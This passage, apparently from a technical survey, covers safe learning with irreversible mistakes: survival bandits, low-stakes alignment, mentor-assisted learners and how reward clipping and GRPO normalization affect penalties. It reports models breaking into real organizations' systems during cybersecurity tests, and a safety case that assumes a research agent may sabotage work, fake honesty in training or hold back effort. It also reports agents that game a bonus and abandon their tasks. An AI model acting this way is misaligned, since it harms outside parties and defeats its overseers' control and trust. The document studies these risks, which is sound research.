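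A learner that doesn't know the best action does worse, by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. Suppose a second action wins 40% of the time. The learner tosses a coin for its first choice, and somebody then tells it which action is better. If it started with the worse one, its chance of ruin is about 0.346 instead of 0.296. Averaged over the coin toss, that first choice adds 0.025 to the probability of ruin. A survivor earns about 200,000 over a million rounds, so the average loss is about 4,900, and over 100 million rounds it is 490,000. Riou and colleagues' proof uses this argument. For any learner, they choose an environment whose best action the learner is unlikely to try first. The regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even if the learner makes no further mistakes.

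Since no policy is best everywhere, they looked for a *Pareto-optimal* one, meaning that any policy that beats it in one environment must do worse in another. They first proved a limit on how far a learner can reduce its risk of ruin. If the budget is divided into shares, one for each action, then each action has some probability of losing its share when the learner plays nothing else. The limit is the product of these probabilities. No policy can have a risk of ruin below this limit in one environment without exceeding it in another. The result assumes rewards of −1, 0 or 1 and excludes actions that never lose.

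If a learner splits a budget of 6 equally between two actions, the action that wins 60% of the time eventually loses its share of 3 with probability 8/27, and the one that wins 40% of the time is certain to lose its share. The learner's probability of ruin is therefore 8/27, or about 0.30. This is more than three times the probability for a learner that knew the better action and used the whole budget on it, which is (2/3)⁶, or about 0.09.

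A simple strategy reaches this limit. The learner divides its budget among the actions and may play any action that has some of its share left, so it is ruined only if every action uses up its share. But a good action with an unlucky start may never be played again. To fix this, Riou and colleagues let the learner redivide its budget once the budget has grown enough. With an initial budget of 6 and a million rounds, this first happens when the budget reaches about 500, by which point a few more losses are no longer dangerous. They proved that the resulting policy is Pareto-optimal in its long-run reward per round. The policy requires the number of rounds in advance, and they conjecture that no policy can be Pareto-optimal without it.

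The action with the highest average reward isn't always the safest. In one simulation, an action that won 50% of the time and lost 40% of the time had an average reward of 0.1. Another won 10% of the time, lost 5% of the time and otherwise did nothing, for an average of 0.05. With a budget of 9, always playing the first action leads to ruin with probability 13%, compared with 0.2% for the second. A third action lost more often than it won. Over 200 runs of 20,000 rounds each, the new policy was ruined in 4.5% of runs, the optimistic algorithm UCB in 10%, and a version of Thompson sampling, another standard method, in 30%. The new policy clearly did better than Thompson sampling, but the difference from UCB is only 9 ruined runs against 20.

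Veroutis and Godin (2024), in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, instead subtract an adjustable penalty for ruin from the expected reward. Their learner estimates its risk of ruin by repeatedly simulating the remaining rounds with rewards drawn from those it has already seen. They tested it with eight actions whose average rewards were close to zero, so that ruin was always a danger. UCB survived 500 rounds in about 20% of runs. The new method survived in 35% with no explicit penalty, because it already counted the reward it would miss after ruin, and in 74% with a penalty of 100. The average final budget also rose, from 0.81 to 1.84. Raising the penalty to 1,000 increased survival by only one more percentage point and lowered the average budget to 1.74.

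### Tests without a complete reset

Sometimes a reset misses some of what a run has affected, and nobody notices. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four such cases. The company was testing whether its models could break into practice targets. It told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models got into the systems of real organizations.

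The tests were supposed to be sealed off, so ending a run should also have ended its effects. But restarting the practice machines did not repair the outside systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two affected organizations the company had managed to reach hadn't detected the intrusions, and repairs were still under way. The company found a fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened.

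The first review covered 141,006 runs and found six that had reached outside systems, or about one in 23,500. These six would barely change an average over all the runs. The runs were tests rather than learning episodes, so no regret bound applied, but the same assumption failed. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, though it also faults the models for recklessness and for disregarding evidence that the systems were real. To model these runs as episodes, we would have to place the true reset when the outside organizations had finished their repairs.

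## Low-stakes assumptions and help from a mentor

AI safety researchers have responded in two main ways to mistakes that a reset can't undo. Some explicitly assume that no single decision can do much harm, and study the problems that remain. Others drop that assumption and let the learner ask a mentor for help before it acts.

### A cap on what one decision can cost

In 2021 the researcher Paul Christiano proposed studying AI systems in *low-stakes* settings, where no small number of decisions matters much. Suppose a system makes T decisions in a row. Christiano's condition, which Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) adopt in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, uses two numbers:

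- ρ is the most that one decision can change the total utility, if the system behaves as intended from the next decision onward.
- k is the delay before retraining, so the system that makes decision t + k has learned from everything up to decision t.

The target is to lose at most about

ρk√T

compared with a system that behaves as intended throughout. This is useful only if ρk, the damage that can happen before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake.

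With a million decisions and a delay of 10, the loss is 10,000ρ. To keep it under 1% of the value at stake, ρ must be below a millionth of that value. This is also the average share per decision, so no decision could matter more than the average one. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, again leaving out constants.

| Decisions (T) | Delay (k) | Largest ρ, as a share of the total value | Largest ρ, compared with the average decision's share |
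|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times |
| 1 million | 10 | 1 in 1 million | The same |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | One hundredth |
| 10 billion | 10 | 1 in 100 million | 100 times |

In this theory, ρ replaces the cap on returns. If each decision is one episode of a contextual bandit with returns between 0 and 1, then ρ = 1. If a failure carries a penalty of C, then ρ = C + 1, the same factor by which large penalties weakened the earlier regret bounds.

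However, ρ also includes a decision's effect on all later episodes. If the delivery robot destroys itself in the first of a million episodes, it loses a million deliveries, so ρ is a million. Even with a delay of 1, the target then allows a loss of a billion deliveries, which guarantees nothing because the robot can lose only a million. If a mechanic restores the robot every 100 episodes, ρ is at most 100 and the target is 100,000 deliveries. A small ρ therefore limits both the loss within an episode, as the cap does, and the number of episodes a mistake can affect, as the reset does.

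### What remains after the assumption

Write U_t(y) for the expected utility if the system gives output y at decision t and behaves as intended afterwards. Let y_t be the output it actually gives and y*_t the intended one. Once the system has given y_t, behaving as intended means giving y*_{t+1} next, so U_t(y_t) = U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}). The intermediate values therefore cancel, and the total shortfall is a sum with one term per decision:

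shortfall = Σ [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)].

Each term is at most ρ. If the training problem is convex, meaning that its error surface has a single valley, ordinary gradient descent on the decisions as they arrive keeps the sum to about ρ√T, and the delay multiplies this bound by k. Nobody has proved this for neural networks, because their training problems aren't convex. Christiano expects something similar to hold anyway, because any weakness in the training method would also limit the well-behaved system in the comparison.

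This argument assumes that the developers can measure U_t well enough to train on it. If they can, they don't have to foresee unusual situations. When situations change, the system may do badly for a while, but it soon learns from the new data and loses at most ρ on each decision in the meantime. The remaining difficulty is finding a good training objective.

Christiano isolates the low-stakes case because it is precise enough for researchers to tell whether a proposal solves it. It is either easier than the full problem or equally hard, and progress on it is useful in both cases. The low-stakes condition also concerns the task rather than the system, so a developer can't satisfy it by assuming the system has good intentions.

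Christiano thinks the low-stakes case still carries serious risk. If ρ is a millionth of the total, a system with a bad objective can lose everything in a million decisions. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. Things could still get steadily worse if people couldn't understand what each step was for.

One could object that the low-stakes condition assumes away the main worry, which is abrupt, irreversible acts. For instance, it requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. Christiano accepts this objection. The proposal divides the problem into low stakes and catastrophes, and starts with low stakes because that half is clearly defined.

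How much this helps with catastrophes depends on how well lessons from safe settings carry over to dangerous ones. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* points out that people sometimes get a complicated thing right the first time, as with the moon landing, usually by practicing in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough. According to the essay, a central part of the concern about AI is that this kind of practice might not work.

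### Making a deployment low-stakes

Buhl and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch a safety case in which the developer has to demonstrate that the stakes are low. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by inventing results.

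The agent works in an offline data center. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the data center. They train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge rewards the winner, and they continue this training during use.

The argument has four parts: training has taught the agent to debate well; an agent that debates well errs in only a small fraction of cases; continued training keeps that fraction small; and errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome. For the last part, Buhl and colleagues conservatively assume that the agent makes its errors as harmful as it can.

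The reset limits how many harmful actions the agent can combine. Suppose a run involves 10,000 actions and one in 1,000 is an error. The agent then has about ten bad actions before the reset, so the developers need to show that ten coordinated actions couldn't cause a disaster. If a single action could cause one, the third part of the argument would fail as well, because retraining would come too late. The developers would instead need evidence that the agent wasn't pretending to be honest during training.

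Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind. Among other gaps, no one can reliably show that the agent has tried its best strategies in training instead of holding some back. The case also assumes that the isolation works, and in the Anthropic tests described earlier it didn't.

### One car to crash

The other response assumes that the learner can do unlimited harm but has someone to consult. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) study a program that learns to copy a human demonstrator. They observe that all earlier formal work on this problem relied on environments that restart, as when a learner gets a new car after every crash. In the abstract of the paper's first version, they describe the focus on restarts as "conveniently limiting the significance of any mistake".

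Their imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and gives each a weight, which it updates whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it uses only the candidates with substantial weight. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act.

Suppose the robot is in the mail room and has two serious candidates. One predicts that the demonstrator takes the corridor 90% of the time and the landing 10%. The other predicts 60% and 40%. The robot takes the corridor 60% of the time and the landing 10%, and asks for help the other 30%. If the first candidate is correct, the total chance of crossing the landing is 10% + 30% × 10% = 13%, compared with 10% for the demonstrator acting alone.

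If the true model is among the serious candidates and the imitator asks for help with probability θ, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator, so an action the demonstrator would never take has probability zero. Cohen and colleagues also proved that θ shrinks over time, because the imitator asks only when the candidates disagree and each answer reduces the disagreement.

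Cohen and colleagues' last theorem limits the probability of any event, however bad, that would be very unlikely if the demonstrator were acting. They argue that a fixed cap on losses is a poor fit for rare events, because people work hardest to prevent the worst outcomes. An increase in risk from one in a billion to 1% should therefore worry us much more than an increase from 1% to 2%.

The numerical guarantees are very weak. Let w be the weight of the true model at the start and α the cutoff for taking a candidate seriously. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model always stays among the serious candidates. If w is 1% and α is 0.1%, this probability is 90%. With A actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is then at most

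A(24/w + 12)/α³,

which is about 12 trillion for the robot's five actions. The robot could ask at each of its 20 million steps without coming near this limit.

With the same numbers, the bound on unlikely events over 1,000 steps is informative only if the demonstrator's chance of causing the event is below about one in 10^1,000,000. In practice, the bound protects only against things the demonstrator would never do. The guarantees also assume that the environment and the demonstrator react the same way whoever is acting. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the poor dependence on w and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

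### Surviving every round

The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues measures survival directly. The payoff in round t, written μ_t, is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The probability of surviving all T rounds is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

A risk of 1% in each of 10,000 rounds gives a survival probability of 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. For a 90% chance of survival, the average risk per round has to be about one in 95,000.

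An ordinary no-regret guarantee therefore isn't enough. Suppose a learner's total regret over T rounds is √T, and all of it is risk of death. Its average risk per round falls from 1% over 10,000 rounds to 0.1% over a million, but its probability of surviving every round falls from about 10⁻⁴⁴ to about 10⁻⁴³⁴.

Plaut and colleagues therefore require the *total* regret to go to zero as the planned number of rounds, T, grows. They define regret as the mentor's probability of surviving all T rounds minus the learner's. Later rounds can't undo a risk the learner has already taken, so the learner has to know T in advance and be more careful in every round of a longer run.

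The learner can query a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. It sees no payoffs, because real systems observe only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. To use the mentor's answers elsewhere, it relies on *local generalization*. If the mentor chose an action in situation x′, then taking that action in situation x changes the survival probability by at most

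L × (distance between x and x′),

compared with the mentor's choice in x. Here L is a constant that the learner doesn't need to know.

### A limited number of questions

Even with a mentor who never fails, the learner can't guarantee survival if the mentor's behavior is too complicated. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that in the worst case the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

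In their proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. They divide this interval into equal sections and toss a coin for each to decide which of two actions is safe there. The other action adds a small risk, highest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges. The risk has to be zero at the edges because the safe action may switch from one section to the next, and local generalization doesn't allow sudden jumps.

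With 10,000 sections and L = 1, the wrong action adds a risk of at most one in 20,000, and one in 40,000 on average. Suppose the learner has a million rounds and asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong about half the time, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Their risks add up to about 11, so the learner has about a one in 77,000 chance of surviving.

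### When the mentor is predictable

The coin tosses leave no pattern to learn. The positive result assumes that the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The *VC dimension* is a standard measure of simplicity. It is the size of the largest set of situations on which policies in the class can produce every combination of answers.

Suppose the mentor crosses the landing unless a sensor shows more than a certain level of water. No rule of this kind turns back at a low reading and crosses at a higher one, so these rules can't produce every combination of decisions for two readings, and their VC dimension is 1.

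This isn't quite enough if an adversary chooses the readings, because it could keep picking ones close to the unknown limit and make the learner guess wrong indefinitely. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by assuming either that the situations contain enough randomness that no adversary can choose them so precisely, or that the class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes such an adversary can force.

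Their algorithm predicts the mentor's choices with a standard learning method, which it updates by asking the mentor at random times. Before it follows a prediction, it looks for an earlier situation, close enough to the current one, in which the mentor chose the same action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor. The learning method limits the number of wrong predictions, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be.

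If n numbers describe a situation, the learner acts wrongly about T^(1/(2n+1)) times and each error adds a risk of about T^(−2/(2n+1)), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The total added risk is about T^(−1/(2n+1)), which goes to zero as T grows. The table gives these quantities for n = 1.

| Rounds | Errors | Extra risk per error | Total extra risk | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 100,000 |
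| 1 trillion | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 10 billion |

The learner makes more errors during the longer run, but they are safer because it requires closer matches. It queries the mentor in 1% of rounds instead of 10%. The logarithm of T alone would raise the total risk in the first row to about 14%.

### Reward without resets

A robot can survive by never leaving the mail room, but then it delivers no mail. The 2024 paper left open whether a learner with a mentor could also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor in an environment with irreversible errors and no resets. In 2025 Plaut and colleagues proved that it can. They use a form of policy regret measured against the mentor, so it counts all the losses that follow an error in a problem like Heaven or Hell.

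The proof has three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

1. *From constant to occasional feedback.* The first problem is to predict the mentor's choices when the mentor reveals the right answer every time. If the learner instead asks at random, k times on average in T rounds, it can run the same algorithm on those k answers. Its regret is then at most T/k times what the original algorithm would have over k rounds.
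2. *From prediction to survival.* The learner adds the distance check, which limits the harm from each wrong prediction.
3. *From survival to reward.* The algorithm stays the same. If its total added risk is at most R for every possible assignment of risks that satisfies local generalization, its regret in reward is at most (T + 1)R.

The third reduction works because the learner never sees the payoffs, so its behavior can't depend on them. The guarantee therefore covers every suitable definition of "catastrophe" at once, including ones that Plaut and colleagues choose afterwards in the proof. They base these definitions on the probabilities of moving between states, and use them to show that, at any step, the learner's chance of being in any given set of states is close to the mentor's.

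The regret then divides into two parts. One comes from being in worse states than the mentor, and is at most R at each of the T steps, or TR altogether. The other comes from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same states, and is at most R.

R goes to zero as T^(−1/(2n+2)), so the regret in reward and the number of queries both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Dividing both by T gives the average regret per step and the proportion of steps with a query. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the effect of the size of the state space.

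| Numbers describing a state (n) | Queries after a million steps | Steps until queries fall to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The learner needs answers from all over the state space, and the number of small regions in that space grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues note that an earlier regret bound for infinite state spaces has the same exponent, even though it assumes every error is recoverable. The slow rate is therefore typical of learning by similarity and doesn't come from irreversible errors. They suggest giving the learner recorded data at the start so that it wouldn't have to ask about everything.

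### An advisor the learner can outperform

The guarantees of Cohen and Plaut and their colleagues compare the learner with the person it consults. Kosoy's earlier *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) bounds regret against the best possible policy, in environments with "traps" that permanently reduce the achievable reward. Kosoy objects to the usual episodic theory because its algorithms, if they work for sufficiently general environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

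The learner can let an advisor choose any action. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability ε. Its other actions can be arbitrarily inefficient.

Suppose a fall now destroys the robot, and the robot has two hypotheses about the landing. Under one, the landing is deadly and the advisor never crosses it. Under the other, it is safe and the best route, and the advisor crosses at least 5% of the time. While both hypotheses remain plausible, the robot never crosses on its own, but it can let the advisor decide and watch. If the advisor crosses even once, the first hypothesis is ruled out and the robot can cross every time from then on. If the advisor hasn't crossed after 100 such decisions, the second hypothesis is very unlikely, because under it the chance of seeing no crossings is at most 0.6%.

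Cohen and colleagues use a similar rule, under which one serious candidate is enough to block an action. But Kosoy's learner also works out which of the safe actions is best, so it can do better than the advisor.

Kosoy gives later rewards less weight, and the effective number of steps, T, depends on how quickly the weights fall. The regret grows as T^(3/4) and the number of delegations as T^(1/4). For a million steps, these are about 31,600 and 32. These figures leave out the number of hypotheses, N, which multiplies the regret bound by N^1.5. With ten hypotheses that factor is 32, and the bound already exceeds the most the learner could lose in a million steps. If the number of hypotheses doubles, it takes 64 times as many steps for the bound to give the same average regret.

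The theorem also covers only finitely many states. Plaut and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because a real system may never see exactly the same situation twice. With finitely many states, a learner could in principle ask about every one. But Kosoy's learner doesn't need a measure of similarity, so it avoids the exponential dependence on n.

### What the help costs

To protect the learner from catastrophe, these methods require a mentor who behaves safely, among other requirements. They don't need a cap on losses, a reset or, unlike the safety budgets discussed earlier, a known safe policy. A mentor with a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe per round has only a 37% chance of surviving a million rounds, and a learner that matches the mentor does no better. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no sufficiently safe mentor exists, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

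The learner also needs a lot of the mentor's time. In the table for n = 1, it asks 100,000 questions in a million rounds. At a minute each, that is about 1,700 hours, or most of a year of full-time work. The mentor has to answer each question before the learner acts. A surgeon supervising an AI system can do this, but nobody could answer queries from a controller that issues a hundred commands a second.

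Learners must also know a class of policies or hypotheses that contains the true one. Cohen and colleagues concede that a computer model of a person will always be somewhat wrong, and their theorems don't cover approximate models. Their theorems allow the demonstrator to act randomly, whereas the 2025 theorem requires a mentor who always does the same thing in the same state.

Judging similarity may be the hardest requirement to meet. An X-ray showing a spot of 3.1 millimeters looks almost the same as one with a spot of 3 millimeters. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimeters, a learner that compared only the sizes could copy the wrong decision. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the two images would place them far apart. Their learner needs exact distances under that description, though it doesn't have to construct the description itself. This amounts to a perfect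 detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

Tests of more practical methods suggest that the quality of the help matters a great deal. In *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026) compared reinforcement learning methods that can consult an existing controller during training but lack the survival guarantees above. They weakened the controllers by tuning them badly, biasing their actions or adding noise to what they observed.

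No method was best overall. Each did well on one kind of task and failed in predictable ways on others. One popular method did worse than learning without an expert when the expert was about as good as an unaided learner could become. On two industrial control tasks with experts of this quality, no method beat the expert within a million steps. Berthelot and colleagues recommend choosing a method based on the expert's quality, how the task ends and what kind of disturbance to expect.

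Plaut and colleagues suggest that when no mentor is available, a learner might become more cautious after bad but survivable experiences, as people do after food poisoning. Their model can't represent this, because the learner receives no information except the mentor's answers.

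## Reward clipping and reward normalization in trained systems

In the theorems, the cap on returns is an assumption about the task. Engineers also limit rewards when they train real systems, but they do it to keep training stable. One very large reward can change a neural network so much that it loses what it has already learned. Limiting rewards this way doesn't provide a guarantee about regret, and it can change which behavior earns the most reward.

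### Clipped rewards in Atari games

The best-known example is DeepMind's program for learning Atari video games. Scores vary greatly between games, so the developers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) warned that this could hurt performance because the agent couldn't distinguish large rewards from small ones. The 2015 version, DQN, clipped all rewards to the range from −1 to 1. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that such an agent receives the same signal for rewards of 1 and 1,000.

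Clipping limits the reward at each step, whereas the cap in the theorems limits the total. An agent that collects 500 clipped rewards can still have a return of 500. Clipping can also change the best policy, which shifting and rescaling whole returns cannot. Suppose the delivery robot is still in the mail room with five steps left, and a fall gives a reward of −1,000. Crossing the landing has an expected return of 0.9 − 100 = −99.1, so the robot should stay where it is. After clipping, crossing appears to have an expected return of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the robot crosses.

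### Adaptive scaling

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) replaced clipping with a method called Pop-Art. DQN learns to predict future reward. Pop-Art keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the targets for these predictions, and trains the network on the normalized targets. Whenever the mean or standard deviation changes, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions in the original units stay the same.

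The normalized value is always within √((1 − β)/β) of zero, where β is the weight of the newest value in the running averages. With β = 0.0001, this limit is about 100, however large the reward is. The limit applies only to the training signal, so a network trained with Pop-Art can still learn that a fall returns −1,000. Multiplying the network's output by the standard deviation and adding the mean recovers the original units.

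Van Hasselt and colleagues first tested Pop-Art on data with rare, very large values. They trained a small network to convert binary numbers between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Ordinary training needed small steps to remain stable on the large examples, and its error hardly fell between them. Normalizing without adjusting the last layer was faster, but each large example disrupted the predictions for the small ones. Pop-Art avoided both the slow learning and the disruption.

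They then compared Pop-Art with clipping on 57 Atari games, and Pop-Art did at least as well on 32. The median difference in score was only 0.4%, but the mean was 34%, because results on individual games changed a great deal. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the clipped agent valued ghosts no more than pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts, which are worth far more. In *Time Pilot*, the Pop-Art agent went straight for a valuable mothership, but the clipped agent scored more in the long run by shooting at everything. Both agents planned only about a dozen seconds ahead.

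Removing the clipping didn't work because the typical size of the training updates then varied between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single setting suited them all. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent trained on all 57 games with unclipped rewards reached a median of 101% of human performance with Pop-Art and close to 0% without it. Later Atari agents mostly compressed large values instead, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

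Reward scale still affects newer learners. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) multiplied every reward in a simple catching game by 1,000. A standard learner's score fell from 0.993 to 0.002, while the same learner with Pop-Art scored 0.996. With rewards divided by 1,000 instead, neither version learned.

### Outcome rewards for language models

Developers often train language models on problems that a program can check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, for example, how the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 learned from mathematics and coding problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If we treat each attempt as an episode, this reward satisfies the assumption of bounded total reward exactly, although the developers chose it because correctness is easy to check.

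A wrong answer to a mathematics problem does no damage, so 0 is a reasonable score for it. But a coding agent can fail by leaving a bug or by deleting the user's files. A reward based only on the final tests gives 0 for both, and if the agent deletes the files and still passes the tests, it gets 1. To distinguish these cases, developers have to add a penalty or a separate safety score.

In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a judge compares whole attempts by agents that use software tools and gives each attempt between 0 and 3 points for safety. Correct formatting earns up to 2 more points. Even the most harmful attempt can therefore lose only 3 points for safety.

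### What group normalization does to a penalty

A large penalty may also have less effect than its size suggests. Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and GRPO gives each attempt an *advantage*:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Subtracting the mean removes the need for a second network to predict the score. Dividing by the standard deviation puts problems with different score ranges on the same scale. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) reports that this division repeatedly makes training more stable and efficient.

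Suppose a model makes eight attempts. Seven succeed and score 1, and one does something destructive and scores −C. The group mean is (7 − C)/8, so the destructive attempt is 7(C + 1)/8 below the mean and each success is (C + 1)/8 above it. The variance is

[7 × (C + 1)²/64 + 49(C + 1)²/64] ÷ 8 = 7(C + 1)²/64,

and the standard deviation is √7(C + 1)/8. The destructive attempt's advantage is therefore

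−[7(C + 1)/8] ÷ [√7(C + 1)/8] = −√7, or about −2.65.

The factor C + 1 cancels. This is the same factor by which a large penalty weakened the regret bounds.

| Score of the eighth attempt | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage with GRPO | Advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | 0.331 | −2.65 | −0.875 |
| −1 | 0.75 | 0.661 | −2.65 | −1.75 |
| −1,000 | −124.125 | 331.05 | −2.65 | −875.875 |

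The first row shows that adding a penalty changes nothing in this group, because an ordinary wrong answer already gets −2.65. The standard deviation here divides by the number of attempts, as in *To Think or Not to Think* (2026). Some programs divide by one less, which gives −2.47 in every row. Pop-Art has the same limit of √7 if β is 1/8, but it keeps the mean and standard deviation and can recover the original units, while GRPO discards both statistics after one update.

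Having a penalty does matter if the other seven attempts fail harmlessly. Without one, all eight score 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. With a penalty of either 1 or 1,000, the destructive attempt gets −2.65 after normalization and each harmless failure gets 0.38.

When a group has only two different scores, the advantages depend on how many attempts received each score, not on the gap between the scores. If four of the eight attempts are destructive, each of those four gets an advantage of −1. If an action destroys something once in 10,000 attempts, that destruction appears in about one group in 1,250, and a larger penalty can't make up for its rarity when the other attempts in the group all have the same score.

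The calculation shows only that increasing the penalty has no effect in such a group, not that a system trained with GRPO is unsafe. An advantage of −2.65 may still be enough to teach a model to avoid an action, especially one it tries often.

### Dropping the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed Dr. GRPO, a version that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They dropped the division for a reason unrelated to penalties, which is that it gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, because the scores in those groups vary little. In the example with scores of 1 and 0, dividing multiplies advantages by about 3 if the group splits seven to one, but only by 2 if it splits evenly.

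Without the division, the size of the penalty affects the advantage again, as the table's last column shows. An advantage of −876 doesn't necessarily change the model 500 times as much as one of −1.75, because training programs usually limit each update in other ways. But a single accident could still dominate what the model learns from many ordinary attempts.

### Three or more distinct scores

The cancellation is also no longer exact if a group contains a third score. Suppose five attempts succeed and score 1, two fail harmlessly and score 0, and one is destructive. These are the advantages after the division.

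| Penalty for the destructive attempt | Success | Harmless failure | Destructive attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.18 | −2.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.379 | 0.376 | −2.65 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 clearly lowers the destructive attempt's advantage, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 hardly changes it. Meanwhile, the difference between the advantages for success and harmless failure almost disappears. From this group, the model would learn to avoid the destructive action but would learn very little about how to do the task.

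*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by normalizing the task reward and the safety cost separately, then weighting and combining the two advantages. Here the task advantages would be those in the first row, and the safety cost would subtract 2.65 times its weight from the destructive attempt and add 0.38 times its weight to the others. Success would keep its lead of 2.07 over harmless failure if the weight on the task reward stayed the same, but in this method the weights add up to 1, so a heavier safety weight lowers the task weight and shrinks the lead. The safety weight has to be applied after normalization, because normalization would cancel an increase in the destructive attempt's cost from 1 to 1,000, as before. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same separation to train robots.

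### Tests with trained agents

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) found the same cancellation with a small bonus instead of a penalty. Language-model agents did simulated household tasks, with 10 points for success and 0 for failure. They also earned a bonus for predicting what they would see next, which could change an episode's total by at most 0.1. Early in training, every episode in a group often failed, and normalization then magnified the small differences in the bonus. The agents learned to make perfect predictions but completed almost no tasks. Cutting the bonus to a tenth didn't help, and success rates ended at 0% or 1% at all three sizes tested. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of agents without the bonus.

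*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) tested an adjustable penalty, like those in the safety-budget algorithms described earlier, meant to limit a small model that reads text and images to at most 10% harmful answers. With ordinary group normalization, the penalty's weight rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but 10.2% of answers to adversarial prompts were harmful, compared with 8.9% without a budget. Normalizing the reward and the penalty separately reduced the harmful share to 7.6%, and correcting a bias in the program that estimated harm reduced it further, to 4.8%. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

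*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also tested penalty size, comparing a weight that varied between 3 and 10 with a fixed weight of 30. The larger weight made every answer safe by the study's measure, but it made many of them much less helpful. Many answers to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe under the smaller weight. Because only the larger weight was fixed, size may not explain the whole difference.

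Girgis and colleagues measured actions in a driving simulator, whereas the previous two experiments measured what models wrote. Their standard score for a scene becomes 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or commits certain other violations. They trained one model directly on this score and compared it with versions that treated those three violations as separate constraints, each with a target of at most 1%. The table gives results for real recorded scenes. PPO is an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate advantages.

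| Training | Scenes with an at-fault collision | Scenes leaving the drivable area | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 21.1% | 0.651 |
| GRPO, violations score 0 | 10.3% | 20.0% | 0.612 |
| GRPO, separate costs, combined before normalizing | 4.5% | 11.3% | 0.743 |
| GRPO, separate costs, normalized separately | 4.3% | 7.2% | 0.774 |
| PPO, violations score 0 | 5.6% | 26.9% | 0.589 |
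| PPO, separate costs | 1.4% | 10.9% | 0.737 |

With separate costs, collisions fell by more than half under both algorithms. The cars also made less progress along their routes, so some of the improvement may come from more cautious driving. Girgis and colleagues think the all-or-nothing score does badly because a single violation removes all information about the rest of the drive.

They also raised the fixed weight on staying in the drivable area from 0.25 to 0.8 and lowered the others. Violations fell from 37.5% to 35.7% of scenes when they combined the scores before normalizing, and from 33.9% to 23.5% when they normalized each score separately. In a small grid world with lava, however, combining first pushed violations well below the permitted 1%, because the penalties' effective weights were larger than intended.

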